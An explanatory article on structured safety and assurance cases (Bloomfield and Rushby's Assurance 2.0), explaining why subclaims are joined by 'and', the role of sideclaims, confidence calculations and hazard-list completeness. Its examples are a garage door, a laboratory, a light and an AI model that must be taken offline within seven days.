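# Splitting a safety claim into subclaims: why they are joined by "and", and when "or" is justified

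## The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some critical property. When that property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and, more recently, autonomous vehicles and AI models. The main claim ("this reactor is safe to operate") is too large for anyone to check directly, so the author splits it into smaller claims and keeps splitting those until evidence can settle each one. Each split raises the question of whether all the smaller claims must hold or just one is enough.

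When a safety claim is split into two subclaims, usually both must hold, though there are exceptions. If the subclaims are wrongly joined by "or", an author can prove one, ignore the other and still present a case that looks finished. Robin Bloomfield (City St George's, University of London) and John Rushby (SRI International, a research institute in California) give an explicit answer to how subclaims should be joined as part of Assurance 2.0, their method for writing and judging assurance cases.

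Testing alone cannot show that a commercial aircraft is safe enough, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. Critical failures must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Showing the required rate by testing would therefore take about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years, and even a thousand copies running in parallel would need more than a century. Authorities certify aircraft anyway because they have other reasons to believe that the software contains few critical faults or none. An assurance case lays out those reasons so that reviewers can challenge them.

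### Claims, evidence and argument

A motorised garage door has a light beam across its opening, and the installer wants to convince the owner that the door will not close on a person. This is the top claim. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system or its surroundings, usually written in ordinary language. The installer supports the top claim with two subclaims: the beam detects anyone standing in the opening, and the motor reverses the door whenever the beam detects someone.

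The installer has a record of trials for each subclaim. In the first set, people of different heights walked through the opening 200 times, and the beam registered them every time. In the second, the installer interrupted the beam while the door was closing, and the door went back up each time. These records are evidence, meaning observations, measurements or experiments that bear on a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) point out in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that a record is only data until someone connects it to a claim.

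The argument is everything that connects the records to the top claim. Part of it joins the two subclaims with "and", because a beam that detects everyone is useless if the motor doesn't respond to it. Another part connects what the installer measured, "The beam registered 200 walkers out of 200", to the claim that is useful to the owner, "The beam detects anyone standing in the opening". The second claim goes much further, since none of the 200 may have been a small child. Bloomfield and Rushby ask authors to state the two claims separately and to justify the move from one to the other.

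### Blocks

In Assurance 2.0, an argument consists of blocks, each of which is one step of reasoning. The usual diagram of a block has the parent claim at the top, the subclaims or evidence at the bottom, and an argument node between them. The node includes a written justification for why the parent claim follows from the subclaims or evidence. Many blocks also have a sideclaim, drawn to one side, which states the conditions under which the step is sound. For the garage door, the sideclaim might be that the beam and the motor are the only parts that matter. It would be false if a spring could snap and let the door drop.

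Blocks connect when the parent claim of one is a subclaim or sideclaim of another. Together they form roughly a tree, with occasional cross-links where one claim supports several others. Each branch ends in evidence, an assumption that the author labels as one and defends, or a reference to an argument developed elsewhere. An author or reviewer who doubts part of the case records the doubt at that point as a defeater. Someone must then refute the doubt, repair the case or accept the doubt as a residual risk.

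Free-form arguments leave an author with what Bloomfield and Rushby call the "bewilderment of choice", and so they allow only a few types of block. There were originally five, and five is still the number that Bloomfield and Rushby give in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), a two-page summary from October of that year. By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, counted six, having added the exact defeater. With the garage door for illustration, they are:

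- Concretion gives a vague claim a more precise meaning: "will not close on a person" becomes "never presses on anything in its path with more than a stated force".
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another that is equivalent for the purpose, as when trials on a workshop door stand in for trials on the same model in the owner's garage.
- Decomposition splits a claim into two or more subclaims, here one for the beam and one for the motor.
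- Calculation works out a value from other claims: a door that closes at 15 centimetres per second and stops within 0.2 seconds travels at most 3 centimetres after the signal.
- Evidence incorporation ties a claim directly to evidence, such as the record of 200 walkers.
- An exact defeater states the precise negation of a claim ("the beam does not detect everyone standing in the opening"), so that refuting it establishes the claim.

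The choice between "and" and "or" arises only when a block has more than one subclaim. Of the reasoning steps Bloomfield and Rushby describe in the 2025 report, concretion, substitution and exact defeater blocks have a single subclaim, while decomposition and calculation blocks have two or more. The choice is mainly a question for decomposition blocks, because the formula in a calculation block needs all its inputs. For example, nobody can work out the 3 centimetres from the speed alone.

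*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a report from the London company Adelard, briefly defines decomposition as partitioning some aspect of the claim, or "divide and conquer". Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report defines it more exactly as dividing a claim into subclaims over an explicit enumeration, such as the components of a system, the hazards it faces, or past, present and future. The enumeration may concern the system, the property or the surroundings. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) reviews Adelard's list of kinds of decomposition. An author can divide the property of security into confidentiality, integrity and availability, or a claim about an aircraft system into claims about the aircraft on the ground, in the air, and passing from one to the other. Rushby added decomposition by hazard to the list, surprised that it was missing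 because it is among the most common ways to organise a safety argument.

The subclaims need not repeat the parent claim on a smaller scale. In one of Rushby's examples, a system must respond within 10 milliseconds, and the subclaims are that its three subsystems take no more than 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. These subclaims support the parent claim only because the times add up to at most 9 milliseconds and, as Rushby notes, only if some assumptions hold about the mechanism that binds the subsystems together.

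### The logic a reader needs

The logic of assurance cases is elementary. It treats each claim as a unit that is true or false and combines the units with a few connecting words. For two claims A and B there are four possibilities:

| A | B | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true |
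| false | false | false | false | true |

"A and B" is a conjunction, which is true only when both parts are true. "A or B" is a disjunction, which is true when at least one part is true. This "or" is inclusive because it allows both parts to be true, unlike the "or" on a menu that offers soup or salad. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) uses the symbols ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and ⊃ for "if … then".

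In the last column, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. It therefore gives no information about B when A is false. For example, suppose the door stays still if the power is off. It does not follow that the door moves when the power is on, because the remote control may have a flat battery. Inferring "if not A then not B" from "if A then B" is a fallacy called denying the antecedent.

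De Morgan's law describes what "not" does to the other two words. To deny that the beam and the motor both work is to assert that the beam fails or the motor fails. To deny that at least one of them works is to assert that both fail. In symbols, where ≡ means "is equivalent to":

¬(A ∧ B) ≡ ¬A ∨ ¬B

¬(A ∨ B) ≡ ¬A ∧ ¬B

So denying a claim turns its "and" into "or", and its "or" into "and". The installer who claims that both parts work must show that each one does, while a sceptic can refute the claim by showing that one part is broken.

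Logicians call an argument valid if its form guarantees a true conclusion from true premises, and sound if its premises are also true. Suppose the first premise is that a door will not close on a person if its beam and motor both work. The other premises are that the beam works and that the motor works. The conclusion that the door will not close on a person follows, so the argument is valid. But if a spring can snap and drop the door even when both work, the first premise is false and the argument is unsound.

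The decomposition is itself a premise of the assurance case. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the premises include the steps of reasoning, and that the top claim is the conclusion. Validity depends on whether the claim one block establishes is exactly the claim the next block uses, which software can check. Soundness depends on what the claims mean, so people have to judge it by reading the justification for each block.

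Suppose the installer had written that the door is safe if the beam works or the motor works. The argument would still be valid, and trials of the beam alone would be enough to support the top claim. The mistake is in the premise that either part working makes the door safe, and only a reader who thinks about what the beam and motor do will catch it.

Assurance 2.0 distinguishes deductive steps from inductive ones. A step is deductive when the subclaims, together with any sideclaim, guarantee the parent claim, and inductive when they only make it likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want deductive steps wherever possible because, they write, "every inductive step harbors an anonymous doubt". Even with deductive steps throughout, a safety case is not a mathematical proof, because its premises are reasonable or plausible rather than certain, and its conclusion can be no more certain than they are.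 Besides true and false, Bloomfield and colleagues use a third truth value, "unsupported", for instance for a claim that nobody has yet backed with an argument or evidence. Treating such a claim as false would confuse missing work with evidence against the claim.

### From structured safety cases to Assurance 2.0

Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since the 1950s, at first as prose narratives about the design of a plant. According to Rushby, this format began to prove inadequate in the late 1970s, when the country was considering an American reactor design that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown. Engineers had no good way to fit computer systems into the narrative. They responded with the "structured safety case", which had to include an argument explaining how the evidence met the goals. Many of the arguments were still hard to find. Wilson, Kelly and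 McDermid reported in 1995 that, in the industrial safety cases they studied, they invariably had to annotate and cross-reference the text to extract the argument.

During that decade practitioners therefore began to structure the argument itself as a visible hierarchy of claims. Two notations from the period remain in use: Claims, Arguments, Evidence, developed at Adelard, and the Goal Structuring Notation, developed at the University of York. But a diagram does not by itself settle what the lines between claims mean. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recall in *Assurance 2.0* that in some early interpretations the lines showed only that the case for a claim contained the cases for its subclaims. On that reading the diagram does not yet make a logical statement, so the question of "and" or "or" has no answer.

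The meaning became more precise in stages. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, analysed the structure of real cases and derived a standard set of blocks from them. A year later Rushby still complained of "a lack of rigorous semantics" in the notations, and assumed that safety arguments would be inductive. The 2020 paper, subtitled "A Manifesto", set the stricter standard: reasoning steps should eventually be deductive, and where an author cannot achieve that, the gap should be openly acknowledged and given special attention. Honeywell, Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas developed a software tool for the method, Clarissa (Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance), on top of Adelard's existing editor for assurance cases.

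The May 2024 report by Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby of the Clarissa team is mainly about defeaters, but one of its examples refutes a claim using a decomposition joined with "or", and they discuss when this is legitimate. They conclude that arguments meant to refute a claim may need "or", but that every decomposition supporting a claim should use "and", except in templates, which are generic arguments that an author fills in for a particular system.

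## Why subclaims are joined by "and"

### Three readings of a split

Engineers who test software need an oracle, a way to decide whether each test's outcome was correct. In the 2020 manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby split the claim that a test process is sound into three subclaims: the oracle is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the tested software is the actual software. They then distinguish structural, inductive and deductive readings of the split.

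Suppose a reviewer finds that the engineers tested an old version of the software. On the structural reading, the case merely has three parts and one is bad, so nothing follows about the parent claim. On the inductive reading, this finding weakens the support for the parent claim, and the reviewer has to judge by how much. On the deductive reading, the step no longer supports the parent claim at all.

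On the deductive reading, subclaims are joined by "and" because a deductive step guarantees its conclusion when all its premises are true. If they were joined by "or", each subclaim would have to be enough by itself, since (A ∨ B) ⊃ C is equivalent to (A ⊃ C) ∧ (B ⊃ C). This fails for a test process, for example, because a sound oracle is not enough to make the process sound.

The three subclaims together are not quite enough, since the process could be unsound for a fourth reason. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a sideclaim that the subclaims cover every threat to the process.

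Together, the subclaims should guarantee the parent claim. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in their paper on confidence that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the parent claim, then either the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. The deductive standard also lets reviewers test every step by asking whether all the subclaims could be true and the parent claim false. If so, they have found a defeater, and the author can often respond by strengthening the sideclaim.

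Rushby's *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments* summarises the traditional defence of inductive steps. No assurance case can prove its top claim, because faults and events occur at random, our knowledge of the world is incomplete and our reasoning may be flawed. If the argument as a whole is inductive, the defenders see no reason why its steps should not be inductive too. Scientists also hedge their laws with "other things being equal". Where a step looks weak, the case's author can add material to increase confidence in it.

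Critics coined the name "natural language deductivism" for the stricter standard as a pejorative, because everyday arguments rarely work like proofs. Bloomfield and Rushby adopted the name. Their version allows uncertainty in the evidence, the assumptions and the sideclaims, but not in the steps between claims.

The defenders are right that this does not make anyone more certain. An engineer who is unsure whether the list of threats is complete is just as unsure after adding the sideclaim "the list is complete". But the diagram now shows the doubt, and someone has to find evidence for the sideclaim or admit that there is none. That is a good reason to make steps deductive where possible, but not to forbid inductive steps at every stage. The manifesto allows them early in development. It suggests that software could attach the sideclaim "something missing here" to each inductive step and leave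 it unsupported as a reminder.

### The formula and its form as a program

A sideclaim states when a step is sound, so the most natural way to write a block has one "if" inside another:

sideclaim ⊃ (subclaim₁ ∧ … ∧ subclaimₙ ⊃ parent claim)

For the garage door: if the beam and the motor are the only parts that matter, then the door will not close on a person if the beam detects everyone and the motor reverses the door. This is logically equivalent to a simpler formula:

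sideclaim ∧ subclaim₁ ∧ … ∧ subclaimₙ ⊃ parent claim

Logically, the sideclaim is one more subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby keep it separate because the conditions on a step are often the main source of remaining doubt, and reviewers examine them better when they are stated on their own.

The same formula can be a line in a computer program. In a logic-programming language such as Prolog, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Bloomfield and colleagues translate a block into this rule:

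`parent_claim :- sideclaim, subclaim1, ..., subclaimn.`

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". Evidence and assumptions become facts, and a query checks whether the top claim is true.

Murugesan, Wong and colleagues automated the translation for the Clarissa tool in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). They tried it on an assurance case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot. One of the resulting rules starts with the parent claim that the ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment. After the `:-`, the rule lists a subclaim that the software has certain "overarching properties" and a sideclaim about using those properties to show compliance.

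The three overarching properties are that the software meets its intent, is correct and is innocuous. Murugesan and colleagues wrote a further rule to check that a case establishes all three. In their example of a failure, the case lacks the claim that the software is innocuous, so the query fails and the program's explanation points to the missing property. If they had joined the three with "or", the query would have succeeded on either of the other two.

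### True, false and unsupported

Bloomfield and colleagues give a decomposition block joined by "and" a simple rule. The parent claim is true if all the subclaims and the sideclaim are true, and otherwise it is unsupported. For the garage door, with the sideclaim true:

| The beam detects everyone | The motor reverses the door | The door will not close on a person |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
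| true | unsupported | unsupported |
| true | false | unsupported |
| false | false | unsupported |

Suppose the installer has finished the beam trials but has not begun the motor trials. The claim about the motor is unsupported, and so is the claim about the door, no matter how many more beam trials the installer runs. If the door claim were a subclaim in a larger case for the whole building, its parent claim would be unsupported too, and so would every claim above it. A reviewer can produce the same effect by attaching a defeater to a single claim, because an unanswered doubt makes that claim unsupported.

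Suppose the installer repeats the trials with small children and the beam misses several of them. This shows that the subclaim "the beam detects everyone" is false, but the table marks the claim that the door is safe as "unsupported", not "false". Calling that claim false would be denying the antecedent, because the installer's premise was only that the door is safe if both parts work. It didn't cover what happens if one part fails. The door may have a pressure-sensitive rubber edge that reverses it at the first touch, which the installer may have left out of the case.

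An exception occurs when the subclaims are equivalent to the parent claim. If "all four tyres are new" is split into one subclaim per tyre, a single worn tyre makes the parent claim false. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that "false" could legitimately pass from a subclaim to its parent here, but the Clarissa software does not pass it on because it does not interpret what claims mean. An author who wants the parent marked false should use an exact defeater.

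Neither "false" nor "unsupported" would justify letting people use the door, but if the top claim is only unsupported, the installer can still try to support it, perhaps with a new subclaim about the rubber edge. If the top claim instead read "this argument establishes that the door is safe", "unsupported" would in practice mean "false".

### Taking an AI model offline within seven days

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model is not capable enough to create unacceptable cyber risk. A company can test before release whether its model helps with familiar kinds of attack, but not with kinds that nobody has yet imagined. For those, the argument relies on watching for novel attacks after release and withdrawing the model quickly. One claim is that this takes at most seven days. Another, in a separate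 branch, is that a novel attack would do at most a billion dollars of harm in that time.

Barrett and colleagues split the seven-day claim into three subclaims:

- Detection: incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day.
- Revision: the company updates the safety case within five days of detecting a novel attack.
- Removal: the company takes the model offline within one day of the top safety claim becoming false.

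The sideclaim is that these activities follow one another without delay, so that the times add up to 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 days.

If "or" joined the subclaims, a successful drill of the shutdown procedure alone would establish the seven-day claim. But a fast shutdown is little use unless staff first notice the attack and work out that the safety case no longer holds. If monitoring takes ten days, the whole process can take 16 days even when revision and removal both run on schedule.

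The argument needs all three subclaims, but the seven-day claim could be true even if one of them is false. If detection takes two days, revision three and removal one, the total is six days, so the detection subclaim is false but the parent claim is true. Inferring that the parent claim is false because a subclaim is false is therefore the fallacy of denying the antecedent. In their calculations, Barrett and colleagues assume that the subclaims are necessary as well as sufficient, although they remark elsewhere that a quicker revision may leave more time for removal.

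Each subclaim also has a confidence, meaning an assessor's probability that it is true. The numbers are hypothetical. Each is the confidence in the subclaim given its evidence, multiplied by the confidence in the sideclaim of the step that brings in the evidence.

| Subclaim | Given the evidence | Sideclaim for the evidence | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 80% | 48% | 52% |
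| Revision | 90% | 90% | 81% | 19% |
| Removal | 80% | 70% | 56% | 44% |

One way to estimate the confidence that all three subclaims hold is to multiply: 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 21.8%. Out of 100 equally likely scenarios, detection succeeds in 48, revision in 81% of those 48 (about 39), and removal in 56% of those 39 (about 22). This calculation leaves out the sideclaim that there are no delays between the activities. Barrett and colleagues give that sideclaim a confidence of 80%, which lowers the result to about 17%.

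They derive the product method by assuming that the subclaims are independent, and then point out that these ones may not be. The same budget and the same team may lie behind all three activities, for instance. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this example does not need independence. By the chain rule of probability,

P(detection and revision and removal) = P(detection) × P(revision given detection) × P(removal given detection and revision)

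The revision subclaim is about what happens once the company detects an attack, and the removal subclaim is about what happens once the safety claim becomes false. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the 81% and the 56% are already conditional probabilities and that the product is exact.

That is right only if the assessor was estimating how likely a timely revision is, given that monitoring caught the attack within a day. We can't tell, because the numbers are hypothetical. The product also gives only the chance that all three subclaims hold. Confidence in the seven-day claim itself could be higher, since a fast revision can make up for slow detection.

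The sum-of-doubts method is more cautious and makes no assumption about how the subclaims are related. Doubt is 1 minus confidence, and doubt in the parent claim is at most the sum of the doubts in the subclaims. For three subclaims with confidences c₁, c₂ and c₃, this gives

confidence in the parent claim ≥ max(0, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − 2)

Here the doubts add up to 52 + 19 + 44 = 115%. Since that is more than 100%, the lower bound is zero. Across the 100 scenarios there are 115 failures, enough to put at least one in every scenario, so in the worst case the three activities never all succeed. In the best case the failures overlap as much as possible, and all three succeed in 48 scenarios. The zero is a guaranteed minimum, not an estimate, so with these numbers the method does not guarantee that all three activities succeed in any scenario.

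### What "and" costs

High confidence is hard to reach when every subclaim has to hold. The seven-day claim depends on seven numbers: the six in the middle columns of the table and the confidence that there are no delays. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 95% confidence in the claim would require each number to be about 99.3% if all seven were equal, whichever of the two methods the assessor used. The argument for this claim is only a small fragment of a full safety case.

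An unnecessary subclaim lowers the product further. Suppose the company adds a fourth subclaim, that it will notify customers within a day of removing the model, and is 90% confident of it. The product drops from 21.8% to 19.6%, although notifying customers doesn't affect how soon the model goes offline. Barrett and colleagues observe that a more thorough safety case can score lower just because it contains more claims.

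Bloomfield and Rushby had noticed the reverse effect, that cutting a branch out of an argument raises the calculated confidence in the top claim. They answer that the step above the cut will no longer be deductive, so the author will have to repair it. But they make an exception for a redundant branch, and the customer notification is redundant.

By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either calculation for general use, though they kept the product for chains like detection, revision and removal. Their newer method depends on why a step has several subclaims. If one subclaim only removes concerns that another has already removed, the parent claim gets the confidence of the stronger subclaim. The logical test still requires every subclaim to be true. Without evidence about notifying customers, the seven-day claim would be unsupported even if the other three subclaims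 were beyond doubt.

The drawback of "and" is that a case may include unnecessary subclaims. The 2020 manifesto warns that too much caution leads to long cases full of evidence included "just in case", and even to the rejection of good systems. But an unnecessary subclaim cannot make a deductive step unsound, and the author can delete it once someone notices that it isn't needed. A mistaken "or" is more dangerous because the case looks finished and nobody has a reason to go back to it.

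Joining subclaims with "and" also exposes a weak subclaim that an average can hide. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA tested several methods of calculating confidence on arguments with one very weak subclaim among many strong ones. Most still gave the parent claim a high score, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their new formulas are not particularly sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They rely on the logical test to reject such an argument first, because reviewers would not accept the weak subclaim as true.

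None of this proves that "and" is always correct. Bloomfield and colleagues introduce their rule for supporting arguments with "In our experience" and offer no theorem or survey of cases to back it. Propositional logic allows an "or" wherever each subclaim is enough by itself. Such steps should be rare in a finished case, because an author who has established one sufficient subclaim can delete the others along with the "or".

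Other methods allow different kinds of step. Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski, for example, have one kind in which all the subclaims are necessary and another in which some are not. Clarissa has a separate disjunctive block, which authors may use even in supporting arguments "should this ever be considered appropriate".

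## The sideclaim that says nothing has been left out

Joining subclaims with "and" requires the author to establish every subclaim on the list, but it doesn't ensure that the list is complete. Suppose a chemistry laboratory has two known hazards, fire and leaks of toxic gas. The safety officer shows that the ventilation system deals with a fire by closing the vents, which starves the fire of air, and with a gas leak by opening them. Both subclaims are true. But the laboratory also has a refrigerator full of chemicals that decompose violently if they get warm, so a long power cut could cause an explosion that neither subclaim covers.

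"The vents deal with fires and the vents deal with gas leaks" therefore does not entail "the laboratory is safe". The step needs one more premise:

the vents deal with fires ∧ the vents deal with gas leaks ∧ there are no other hazards ⊃ the laboratory is safe

The refrigerator makes the third premise false, so it is not a counterexample to this step. Anyone who looks for evidence that there are no other hazards might find the refrigerator.

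Bloomfield and Rushby ask for slightly more when an author decomposes a claim over hazards. The sideclaim must establish that the author has identified all the hazards, and that the subclaims cover them individually and in combination.

### What a sideclaim can assert

In their two-page summary, Bloomfield and Rushby give two typical sideclaims: that the subclaims partition the parent claim, and that the parent claim distributes over the components listed in the subclaims.

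The cases in a partition must be complete, so that everything falls into at least one of them, and disjoint, so that nothing falls into more than one. The logic requires only completeness. If the officer checks the laboratory from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. and again from 5 p.m. to 8 a.m., the hour from 5 p.m. to 6 p.m. is checked twice, which wastes time but leaves no gap. Overlap becomes a problem when an assessor adds up numbers over the cases, because the shared hour then counts twice.

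A property distributes over the parts of a thing if the whole has the property whenever every part has it. If every part of a toy is free of lead, including the paint and the glue, the toy is too. Weighing less than 100 grams does not distribute, since ten light parts can make a heavy toy. Safety does not distribute either, because two medicines may each be harmless but dangerous together. An author can therefore list every part, prove each one safe and still be wrong about the whole.

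The building blocks that Bloomfield and Netkachova published in 2014 carry conditions of this kind, under the name of side-warrants. The side-warrant of a decomposition has to ensure that the subclaims together imply the parent claim. For a system X with parts X₁ to Xₙ and a property P, that means:

P(X₁) ∧ P(X₂) ∧ … ∧ P(Xₙ) ⊃ P(X)

This generally holds if P distributes over the parts and over whatever binds them together, like the glue in the toy. The subclaims may also concern a different property for each part, as with the three subsystems whose response times of 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds keep the whole system under 10. The condition then becomes:

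P₁(X₁) ∧ P₂(X₂) ∧ … ∧ Pₙ(Xₙ) ⊃ P(X)

A good sideclaim gives the reason why the subclaims imply the parent claim, such as that there are no other hazards or that nothing in the glue contains lead. The sideclaim "if the subclaims are true, the parent claim is true" would make any decomposition deductive, but it would be useless because a reviewer would not know what to check.

Some steps need other conditions, for instance that two backup systems do not fail from the same cause. In the argument about taking an AI model offline within seven days, the sideclaim is that detection, revision and removal follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues call this sideclaim a "warrant clause" and value it for showing developers and reviewers where doubts about the step could arise. This condition on timing is also a completeness claim, because it implies that no fourth period has been left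 out of the count.

A sideclaim is logically one more premise, but it often needs a different kind of evidence from the subclaims. The officer can test the vents to gather evidence about fires and gas leaks in the laboratory. The sideclaim "There are no other hazards" says that the officer's list of hazards is complete, which testing the vents can't show.

This sideclaim is also the premise that authors are most tempted to leave out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* often omits it from its outlines for conciseness, but warns that a real application would have to detail and justify it.

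### Two hazards, three cases

In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby work through a safety argument over two hazards. They conclude that it needs three subclaims, rather than the two that seem natural: one for Hazard 1 alone, one for Hazard 2 alone and one for both together. In the laboratory, each of the officer's subclaims was true of its hazard on its own. But the vents should close for a fire and open for a gas leak, so neither response is right if a fire breaks out during a leak.

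Even three cases may be too few. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that a hazard could occur again while the system is still dealing with the first occurrence. They settle on three by supposing, for example, that the third case means "everything else".

Two hazards that may each be present or absent give four combinations, and the original three cases omit the one where neither is present. The refrigerator belongs in that missing case, because the laboratory explodes without a fire or a leak. If the third case is read as covering everything else, the list is complete by definition, but the difficulty moves from the sideclaim to the third subclaim, which now has to establish that the laboratory is safe in situations nobody has thought of.

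To calculate confidence in such an argument, Bloomfield and Rushby give each case a weight, which is its share of the total risk. The weights add up to 100%. The assessor then estimates how far the argument succeeds within each case:

| Case | Share of the risk | Confidence within the case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1 alone | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Hazard 2 alone | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
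| Other cases | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 90.5% |

Suppose there are 1,000 equally worrying ways the system could turn out to be unsafe. Hazard 1 alone accounts for 600 of them, and the argument rules out 540 of those. It also rules out 285 of the 300 that involve Hazard 2 alone, and 80 of the remaining 100. In total, it rules out 905 and leaves 95. The cases have to be disjoint because a way that belonged to two of them could be counted twice.

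All of this assumes that the three cases are disjoint and complete. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 99% confidence in that sideclaim and multiply 0.905 by 0.99 to get about 89.6%.

The three subclaims are joined by "and", so all of them must pass the logical test before their weighted average is taken. The average then measures how much of the worry they remove together, since each one removes worry only in its own case.

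The sideclaim affects the result much more than the smallest subclaim does. If confidence in the third case falls from 80% to 70%, the final figure falls by one point, to 88.6%. The same ten-point drop in confidence in the sideclaim, from 99% to 89%, lowers the final figure by nine points, to 80.5%.

Without the sideclaim, an author could raise the total by forgetting a case. Suppose the third row is left out and its weight is shared out in proportion, so that Hazard 1 has two thirds of the risk and Hazard 2 has one third. The total rises from 90.5% to 91.7%, because the forgotten case was the weakest. A reader couldn't tell from the remaining two rows that a case is missing. Only lower confidence that the list of cases is complete can bring the total back down.

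The weights need justifying as well. Graydon and Holloway, the NASA researchers who test confidence methods, take two equally weighted subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. They then replace the first with ten smaller subclaims at 95% each, and the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived. They reply that partitions usually follow natural divisions, and that a tenth of a test campaign would earn less confidence than the whole. A more direct remedy is to keep the weights fixed, so that the ten smaller subclaims share the half of the risk that the original had and the average stays at 72.5%.

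### A light that works now

A list of cases can also look complete because the parent claim is vague. Bloomfield and colleagues imagine that an electrician has installed a new light and someone wants assurance that it works. They split the claim "the light is OK" into three subclaims: the bulb is OK, the switch is OK and the wiring is OK. A sideclaim adds that these are the only cases to consider. If the three subclaims and the sideclaim are well supported, then the parent claim is true.

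A reviewer now attaches a defeater to the sideclaim, saying that the three cases are not enough. For example, the light may have to keep working for some minimum time, not just work now. Unless someone refutes the defeater, the sideclaim is unsupported, and so is the claim that the light is OK, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the bulb, the switch or the wiring.

The reviewer has found a gap in the period the claim covers. "Bulb, switch and wiring" may well be a complete list of parts, but "OK" had come to mean "OK now" without anyone deciding that it should. Bloomfield and colleagues remark that in a more developed case the defeater would probably indicate a missing concretion step, which gives a vague claim a precise meaning.

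Their suggested repair starts by defining "OK" in a concretion block below the top claim. "OK" could mean working now and continuing to work for a specified time under a specified pattern of use. A decomposition below that block would then have one subclaim about the present and one about the future, and both would have to hold.

Nobody can check whether a list is complete without knowing exactly what the parent claim means. The same three components may be enough for "the light comes on when I press the switch" but not for "the light will come on next winter". If the claim were "the light is safe", the list might also have to include the height of the ceiling and whatever hangs near the bulb. An author who makes a parent claim more precise late in the work should therefore recheck the sideclaim, even if none of the subclaims has changed.

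### When the hazard list hardly counts

Graydon and Holloway tested how much the completeness of a hazard list matters in a method by Zhao and colleagues. That method turns an argument into Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that link uncertain statements and give probabilities for how each depends on others. In the example, the top claim is that System S is safe. One subclaim is that the engineers have identified and eliminated Hazard A, and another is that they have done the same for Hazard B. A further claim is that the list of hazards is complete.

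Zhao and colleagues had 85% confidence in the list. Graydon and Holloway changed this to 99.9% and then to 0.01%, which amounts to near certainty that hazards are missing. Bloomfield and Rushby ran the same figures through their own method, taking the 90% confidence in the combined subclaims that Zhao and colleagues assume:

| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence in safety, Zhao and colleagues | Confidence in safety, Bloomfield and Rushby |
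|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.404% | 0.009% |

In the middle column, going from near certainty that the list is complete to near certainty that it is not costs less than four points. Graydon and Holloway judge this implausible, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree. The three results in that column fit a simple formula:

confidence in safety = 86.4% + 3.6% × confidence in the list

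However bad the list is, the result cannot fall below 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that under their own method, an argument with 0.01% confidence in its sideclaim would fail the logical test and never reach the calculation. In the other two cases their method multiplies the confidence figures, so doubt about the list lowers the result in proportion, as in 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%. They blame the failure on generic networks that ignore the particular argument, and they still recommend belief networks built for the case at hand.

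Multiplying is the better choice, but the 0.009% needs careful reading. An assessor who is sure that the list is missing a hazard need not be sure that the system is unsafe. The missing hazard may be one that the design happens to withstand. To conclude that the system is unsafe because the sideclaim is false would be denying the antecedent again, this time with numbers. The full calculation has two terms:

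P(safe) = P(safe given a complete list) × P(complete list) + P(safe given an incomplete list) × P(incomplete list)

The product keeps the first term and drops the second, so it is a minimum, the part of the confidence that the argument itself provides. In the formula that fits Zhao and colleagues' results, the system is 90% likely to be safe if the list is complete and 86.4% likely if it is not, as though unlisted hazards were almost harmless. Setting the second figure to zero is pessimistic, but the argument contains no information about unlisted hazards, so a safety case should not count the chance that the system is safe despite an incomplete list.

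The logical test is easy to apply when the sideclaim has a 0.01% chance of being false. It is harder to apply when that chance is 15%, because reviewers have to decide whether to accept the sideclaim as true anyway.

### How to justify completeness

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it "can never be declared perfect". Trials of a garage door can show that the beam fails to detect small children, but no trial produces a list of the hazards the engineers forgot.

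The evidence therefore has to come from how the team searched for hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby would support the sideclaim with evidence that a competent team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. They judge the method by its historical record and rationale, not by the number of hazards it finds, which would be easy to inflate by splitting one hazard into ten. The argument uses the list of hazards and cites the evidence that the team compiled it properly, but leaves out the details of the analysis.

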